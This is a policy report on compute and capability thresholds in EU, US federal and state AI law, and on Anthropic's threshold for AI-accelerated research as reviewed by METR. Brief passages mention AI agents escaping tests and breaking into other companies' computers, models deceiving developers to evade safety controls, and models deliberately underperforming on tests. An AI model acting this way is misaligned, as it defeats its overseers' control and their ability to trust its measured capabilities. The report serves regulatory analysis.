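EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The act's threshold was therefore about a fifth of that amount.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now about a fiftieth, or less, of the computation used in the largest training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may have used more, but leading developers seldom publish their totals. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 50 in about two years and five months.

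The Commission's guidelines state that the level required for "high-impact capabilities" should rise as models improve. A new model that barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be among the most advanced, so under this interpretation its developer has a good case for an exemption. As the threshold becomes more outdated, the presumption will be wrong for more models, and the Commission will have to consider more exemptions if it wants the class to match the definition.

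However, developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computation. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today may well be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which used about twice that much. It could then be at least as dangerous as the models lawmakers had in mind, even though it is far behind the current leaders. The act's definition would probably exclude it, but a threshold based on a fixed level of danger would include it.

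### How many models have crossed the line

The act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but the best-known public counts are estimates from Epoch AI. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries from 12 developers. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, with 14 labeled low-precision and 10 speculative. When a developer has published too little, Epoch's researchers often estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they try it on models whose compute is known. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they give no figure and infer from performance and the developer's resources that the model is above the threshold. Six others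 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, so a small error could put them on the wrong side of the threshold.

The list also differs from the legal class. It includes a Meta model that was still in training, and models from Chinese companies that may not offer them in the EU. Developers who put their models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Published counts of models above the threshold in spring 2026 range from 12 to more than 30, and all of them cite Epoch AI. The trade site Tech Jack Solutions gave the lower figure in April, in *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*. It gave the higher figure in May, in *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled*, then returned to 12 later that month.

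The number of models ever trained above a fixed threshold cannot fall, so these figures must measure different things, or at least one is wrong. Kumar and Manning had already put the number at about 30 in April 2025, so the May 2026 figure was not evidence of recent growth.

The counts may well differ because they cover different parts of Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI separates "notable" models, which are historically important, widely used or otherwise significant, from "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. It also labels each record by how uncertain it is, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 30. Counting only well-documented models would give a much smaller number than including the speculative ones. The site did not explain which models it had counted. Somebody may also have confused models with developers, since the 33 models on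 the older list came from 12 companies.

The true total for 2026 is probably well above 30, because Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025 and developers have released many large models since.

### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the threshold by projecting the total computation for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. They used Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

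They first estimated how fast total computation would grow. Historical records suggested a factor of 6.3 a year, while a detailed study of chip production and data centers suggested 3.4. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an estimate of about 4.1. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research.

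Next they split the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed this pattern would continue because it had been stable for years. They also guessed the largest model's share, which had mostly been between 10% and 50%. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counted the models above each threshold.

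Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar approach, but started from investment in the largest training run. It forecasts how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, a figure that also appears in US rules.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
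| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. In both forecasts, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year.

The Joint Research Centre study forecast anywhere from 25 to about 2,000 models above 10^25 FLOP for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which shows how uncertain these numbers are.

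None of these forecasts directly predicts the size of the legal class. The class could be smaller than forecast because some models will never reach the EU market, some image and video models may not qualify as general-purpose, and developers might avoid releasing models that the act covers. It could also be larger, because the forecasts rely on records of notable models, which miss some less famous ones, and leave out models that other companies modify so heavily that those companies become responsible for them.

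Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That number would stay roughly stable, unlike the number of models above a fixed threshold.

### The debate on updating the threshold

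The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on how it might update the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. On October 14, the Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues. The experts had also contributed to the July guidelines, but their proposals are not the Commission's position.

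By early 2026, the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex, reports that enforcement procedures were at the top of the list and that work on the criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority. It was unclear whether that work would wait until after 2026. If it does, the Commission may revise the threshold before it revises the other ways of identifying these models.

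By April 9, 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27. It mainly gives companies more time to meet the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation does not suspend or delay the duties of general-purpose model developers. Mondaq does not mention the 10^25 threshold among the main changes, so lawmakers seem to have left it to the Commission.

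The Commission's enforcement powers began six days later, on August 2. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says the AI Office had already spent a year in technical discussions with developers and planned to use its formal powers only if continuing or intensifying those discussions was not enough. Most of the relevant developers had also signed a code of practice, under which they define their own risk tiers.

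This approach could make the Commission's interpretation hard for outsiders to follow. Officials can settle many questions in private discussions, and the guidelines commit them to protecting confidential business information. They must give reasons for formal decisions on exemptions, but companies may prefer to resolve doubts about their estimates before a formal decision is needed.

### Raising the number

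Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably do not pose systemic risks. The AI Office has limited staff, and a thorough evaluation takes a lot of expert time. A threshold of 10^26 would be a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4, just as 10^25 was a fifth of that used to train the largest model in 2023.

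They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Training computation grows about four- or fivefold annually, so the threshold would have to roughly double at each review to keep pace, and a single increase to 10^26 would soon be outdated.

Raising the threshold would also free the developers of some capable models from their duties. Developers can now reach a given level of ability with less computation than in 2023, and many models improve their answers by doing extra computation when they respond, which the training total does not include. The Commission could still designate a capable model below the new threshold, but it would have to examine each one individually, and the duties would start only when it informed the developer of its decision.

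### Keeping the number

A stable threshold is easier to plan around. Large training runs usually take two to six months, so a changing threshold could move before a company finishes one. Developers who think their model is harmless can already ask for an exemption.

There is also a safety argument for the 10^25 threshold. A model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. If more companies can train such models each year, a growing class may accurately reflect a growing number of risks. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but note that society may also learn to defend itself against older models.

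This argument fits the act's general concern with public safety better than it fits the definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. The Commission would also need enough staff to supervise possibly hundreds of models.

### Replacing the number

A threshold tied to the largest training run would match the moving definition and keep the class at a manageable size, but it would make a company's legal position depend on what its competitors do. A developer might not know whether its model was covered until a rival announced a larger one, and leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues therefore lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

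Another option is to measure capability directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in another Joint Research Centre study, propose combining a model's scores on several tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming into one score. A statistical method would set the weight of each test, and the Commission would compare the combined score with a reference model's. Experts would update the system every six months.

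Test scores measure the capabilities in the act's definition more directly than computation does, but they are available only after training, too late for an early warning. Developers could also make a model underperform on purpose, though the proposal includes measures against this. Tests also go out of date, because once most leading models score near the maximum, the results no longer show which are more capable.

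Computation and test scores do not measure how many people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact with a model directly, through an app or through other companies' software. A biased model with a very large audience could cause widespread harm even if it is far from the most advanced. The proposed measure is intended to complement the others, and the Commission could already consider it when designating a model, since Annex XIII includes market reach and the number of users.

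## US compute thresholds for frontier AI

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but its rules for the largest models mostly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Joe Biden introduced that number as a temporary figure in an October 2023 order, which President Donald Trump revoked fifteen months later. The number remains in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

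### Executive Order 14110

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. The order defined the dual-use kind mainly by a legal standard, which covered models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or by enabling powerful cyberattacks. Models with safeguards still counted. Paul Scharre explains in an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS (2023) that other people can easily train safeguards away.

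Companies had to describe their development plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how they tested for dangerous capabilities. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define the class in technical terms and keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes both thresholds.

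In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The class was nearly empty while the order was in force. Outside researchers know of no model released in those fifteen months that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Companies also had to report models they were still developing, so the government may have received confidential reports of larger ones. At least one model, ESM3, probably crossed the biological threshold. This protein model, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the limit.

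ESM3's training data included protein structures as well as sequences, and the order gave no test for whether data were "primarily" sequences. It also did not specify whether the total included later fine-tuning or the computation used to make synthetic data. Like the EU's threshold, the order's threshold counted all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision. Commerce never issued a final rule, so companies never got binding answers.

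It also remained unclear how the compute threshold related to the order's description of a dangerous model. Under the temporary thresholds, developers had to report harmless models above 10^26, but not models below it that matched the description because they could help someone build a weapon.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics objected to the bill because it created new liability for harms and required developers to include a way to shut their models down. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

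The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. This settles one question that Biden's order left open, but the definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

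A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law can therefore apply before a training run reaches that threshold.

The second half of that definition affects companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 7 × 10^25 to improve it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes responsible for a new model, because it has used more than a third of the original amount of computation. In California it is probably not a frontier developer, because its own computation is below 10^26.

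A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what each group must do.

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | Yes | Yes, with more detail |
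| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The revenue threshold is meant to identify developers with plenty of resources, but revenue is an imperfect proxy for resources. A startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet would fall below the threshold. Like the Durbin Amendment's asset threshold, the figure is not indexed to inflation.

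The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, its Attorney General can sue for penalties, and its Department of Technology reviews the definitions. None of the three designates individual developers, so each company must first decide for itself whether it is covered.

The law also sets a threshold for incidents, defining a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill, as summarized by the California State Assembly, set the number of people at 100.

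CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that companies must tell the state only about incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has become real. The National Law Review gives a longer list, which includes unauthorized access to a model's weights and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Even under that list, a company might not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, if the agent hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. Several such break-ins came to light in 2026, and supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold.

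### California's yearly review

The Department of Technology must review the three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As in the EU, the threshold is a fixed number, although the models it is meant to cover change as AI advances. In late 2025 few models exceeded 10^26, according to Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. If Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027 is roughly right, many of them will no longer be among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

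But the legislature also acknowledged, in the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. Raising the threshold would exclude more of those models from the law.

The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A training computation threshold is simple and lets developers tell in advance if they are covered, but outsiders cannot easily check it, as in the EU. The department must follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

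Only the legislature can adopt the department's recommendations, though lawmakers had considered letting officials make such changes themselves. One version of the California Legislature's SB 1047 would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update the class of covered models by regulation every year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers were covered, but amendments replaced that power with the yearly report. The class can still grow without a new law as more models cross 10^26, but no state agency can update that threshold, whereas the European Commission can update its own.

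### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

As first signed, the RAISE Act covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Computation gets cheaper as chips improve, so the cost condition would have excluded a growing share of models just above 10^26 operations. The act also covered some models distilled from a frontier model if computation for the new model cost more than $5 million, which could have included models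 whose own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's test for a frontier model and dropped the cost condition. They also changed the test for a large developer from spending on computation to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the second change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. As a result, the act covers cheaper models, but developers that spend heavily on computation and earn little revenue avoid those duties.

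New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, a phrase that California's definitions lack. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can accept compliance with federal rules as an alternative way of reporting incidents.

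### One developer under both laws

A hypothetical company in Texas sells an AI model in California and New York. In early 2026 it finishes the main training run, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the computation cost $90 million. The company's revenue was $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026.

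| Law | Status in 2026 | Status in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Outside the class | Outside the class |
| RAISE Act as amended | Law not yet in effect | Large frontier developer |

The company crosses the threshold for a frontier developer only because California and New York both count the training that followed the main run. It becomes a large developer in 2027, without changing the model, because the law uses the previous year's revenue. The first version of New York's law would not have covered the company, because the company spent less than $100 million.

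If the company never releases the model and uses it only inside its Texas offices, New York's law would probably not apply, because nobody developed, deployed or operated the model in New York. California's definitions don't require activity in the state, and California expressly requires large developers to report on risks from internal use. Whether it could enforce that requirement against a company with no other connection to the state is a separate constitutional question.

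A research startup with no revenue that spent $300 million training a model above 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the first version of New York's act. Under the amended act and SB 53, it would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

### State action in 2026

California's agencies started slowly. In February 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official incident reporting system, though its website listed a contact for companies. The Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions until June 1.

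After break-ins by AI agents made the subject urgent, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. He asked for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024, and on extending the definition of a critical safety incident to cases where developers lose control of a model. He also set deadlines in 2027 for agencies to carry out two new laws on outside auditors and evaluators.

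The resulting report recommends letting officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to November 16. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. This would let California single out a particular model under a legal standard, a power SB 53 does not provide.

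The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use. The 10^26 threshold does not measure this use, because even huge amounts of computing power used by AI agents to run experiments would not necessarily count toward any one model's training total.

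None of these proposals is law. On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so agencies could begin preparing for bills that lawmakers had just drafted. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the new legislature meets on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, wants to put independent verification and shutdown authority into law. New York's office has no law to enforce until January.

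### Federal attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them at the federal level since 2025. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A House bill from that September, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, would impose a temporary moratorium (Congress Docket, 2025). The last recorded action on it was a referral to committees in December 2025. That month, Trump also signed an executive order to limit state AI regulation, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

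A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The administration can challenge one in court or ask Congress to override it, but an override looks unlikely for now. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (December 4, 2026), Wiblin reported hearing in Washington that an override was "basically off the table" for the rest of the current session. He supports California's plan, but the lack of movement on the House bill is consistent with his account. He considers a lawsuit the bigger danger to state rules.

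The next Congress seems less likely to override the states, because Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump could still veto strong federal rules, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Until Congress acts, federal oversight of new models rests largely on a voluntary process that Trump created in June 2026, under which developers can share models with the government before release.

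### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter federal bill on September 23, 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. It classifies systems by what they can do as well as by how much computation went into them.

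The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A system that equaled people at many tasks but surpassed them at none would be superintelligent only under the summary's description.

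The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system, even for internal use, if it has a single "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and the first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

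Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. It cites a press release in which the sponsors claim that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers any system that can "automate" it. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and people could face up to 20 years in prison.

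The sponsors do not present the bill as aimed only at future systems. Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans. Their summary describes a government department that would supervise removing dangerous capabilities and destroying superintelligent systems, so a developer might be able to keep a current model after removing the banned capability. It is unclear how a developer could remove a model's ability to do AI research, which relies on the same programming and reasoning skills that make the model useful for other work.

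Reason's reading of the text is persuasive, but the sponsors' stated target is narrower than the bill's wording. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar wants to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. A model that helps human researchers work much faster does not fit that description, but it could have the first precursor trait. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

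"Could lead to" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation by whoever enforces the law. A new AI department could argue that a possibility is enough, as EPA did with "may present substantial danger". In a criminal case, however, judges traditionally resolve genuine doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favor.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested that the next Congress could pass a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which might win some Republican support. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much human involvement exempts a system from the ban.

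## Risk tiers that AI companies define and apply themselves

The largest AI developers also set their own risk thresholds and decide when their models have crossed them. These thresholds describe dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They began as voluntary policies. The EU and California now expect the biggest developers to have them, but let each company choose and interpret its own.

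### Tiers and forecasts in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of models with systemic risk a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Under the safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

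For each of these, the company defines its own tiers. It must base them on what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

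Suppose a company has three tiers for cyberattacks and its best model is in tier 1. The company forecasts that it will reach tier 2 in 2029 but reaches it in 2027. The EU's AI Office can then ask why the forecast was wrong and whether the tier 2 safeguards were ready. The code does not fix the distance between tiers, so a company can avoid these questions by setting tier 2 so high that it is unlikely to get there soon.

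METR (2025) published a template for a company framework. The template draws mainly on the code and has a separate heading for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers. In March 2026, the code's signatories met to discuss forecasting the tiers. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, they met again on July 17 to discuss model safety, systemic risk management, and copyright.

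### What regulators can check

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows the thresholds to have several tiers and does not require a forecast.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office gets the full text, and the public may get a summary | Everyone, but the company can redact sensitive parts |
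| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Changes to the framework | The company sends the new version to the AI Office | The company publishes important changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| Tests by the regulator | The Commission can test a model itself | SB 53 gives the state no such power |

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that does not follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The state cannot sue a company merely for setting a threshold too high. This gives companies a reason to keep their published promises, but it may also encourage them to write vague thresholds, which are harder to violate.

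The Commission has more room to object, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. It could find that a company followed its own framework and still did too little. But officials could dispute the company's account only if they knew a great deal about the model's abilities, and much of that information comes from the company.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

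Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI. The worry is that each new model could help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to check that each is safe.

Anthropic's policy in force in spring 2025 measured progress in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The threshold was an observed or projected increase of roughly 1,000-fold in the leading model's effective compute in a single year. That equals two years of growth at the 2018 to 2024 rate, which Anthropic estimated at about 35-fold a year (35 × 35 is roughly 1,000).

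Anthropic now measures its own pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the company's current threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it is close to having. The other is its models improving twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before.

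The doubling has to meet several conditions. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further. The threshold's wording is "observe or expect", so a forecast of such a doubling can be enough, as in the 2025 version.

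Doubling how much each researcher gets done does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can all fail.

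### The August report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that research could accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate it.

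In its next report, published on August 14, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less sure than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), partly because its models now did too well on its best research tasks for the scores to be informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

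METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that speed, two years of progress would take about 12.2 months, so Anthropic would fall short of its threshold by less than a week. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

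In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not, so METR mainly disagreed with how Anthropic's August report had described a close judgment.

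### METR's assessment of the pace

METR published a broader study the same day, November 5. Anthropic had given it data from August 12 to October 29, including test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and not all its members agreed with the conclusion.

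Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and most of those assumptions fit the data about as well. Anthropic's scores had also risen rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

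METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's threshold requires automation to account for only a substantial part of a doubling, so 80% would be enough, but that share would fall short if the policy required AI to double the pace by itself.

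Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the published conclusions and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened. It also said in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

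On November 10 Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report was about a single model and the amendment was about where the company's research is heading.

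The words "or expect" made the difference.

| Basis | Estimated pace, compared with before | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 | No |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 | Just short, but plausibly yes |
| METR's benchmark analysis, October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Unclear |
| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | About as likely as not |
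| Anthropic's expectations, November | Not public | Yes, according to Anthropic |

If the policy had covered only observed progress, Anthropic could have kept saying that it was slightly below the threshold. The published estimates were about as close to 2 in August as in November, although METR calculated them differently. Zinner found no entry on Anthropic's policy page dated after the August report, so the company seems to have changed its answer without revising the policy.

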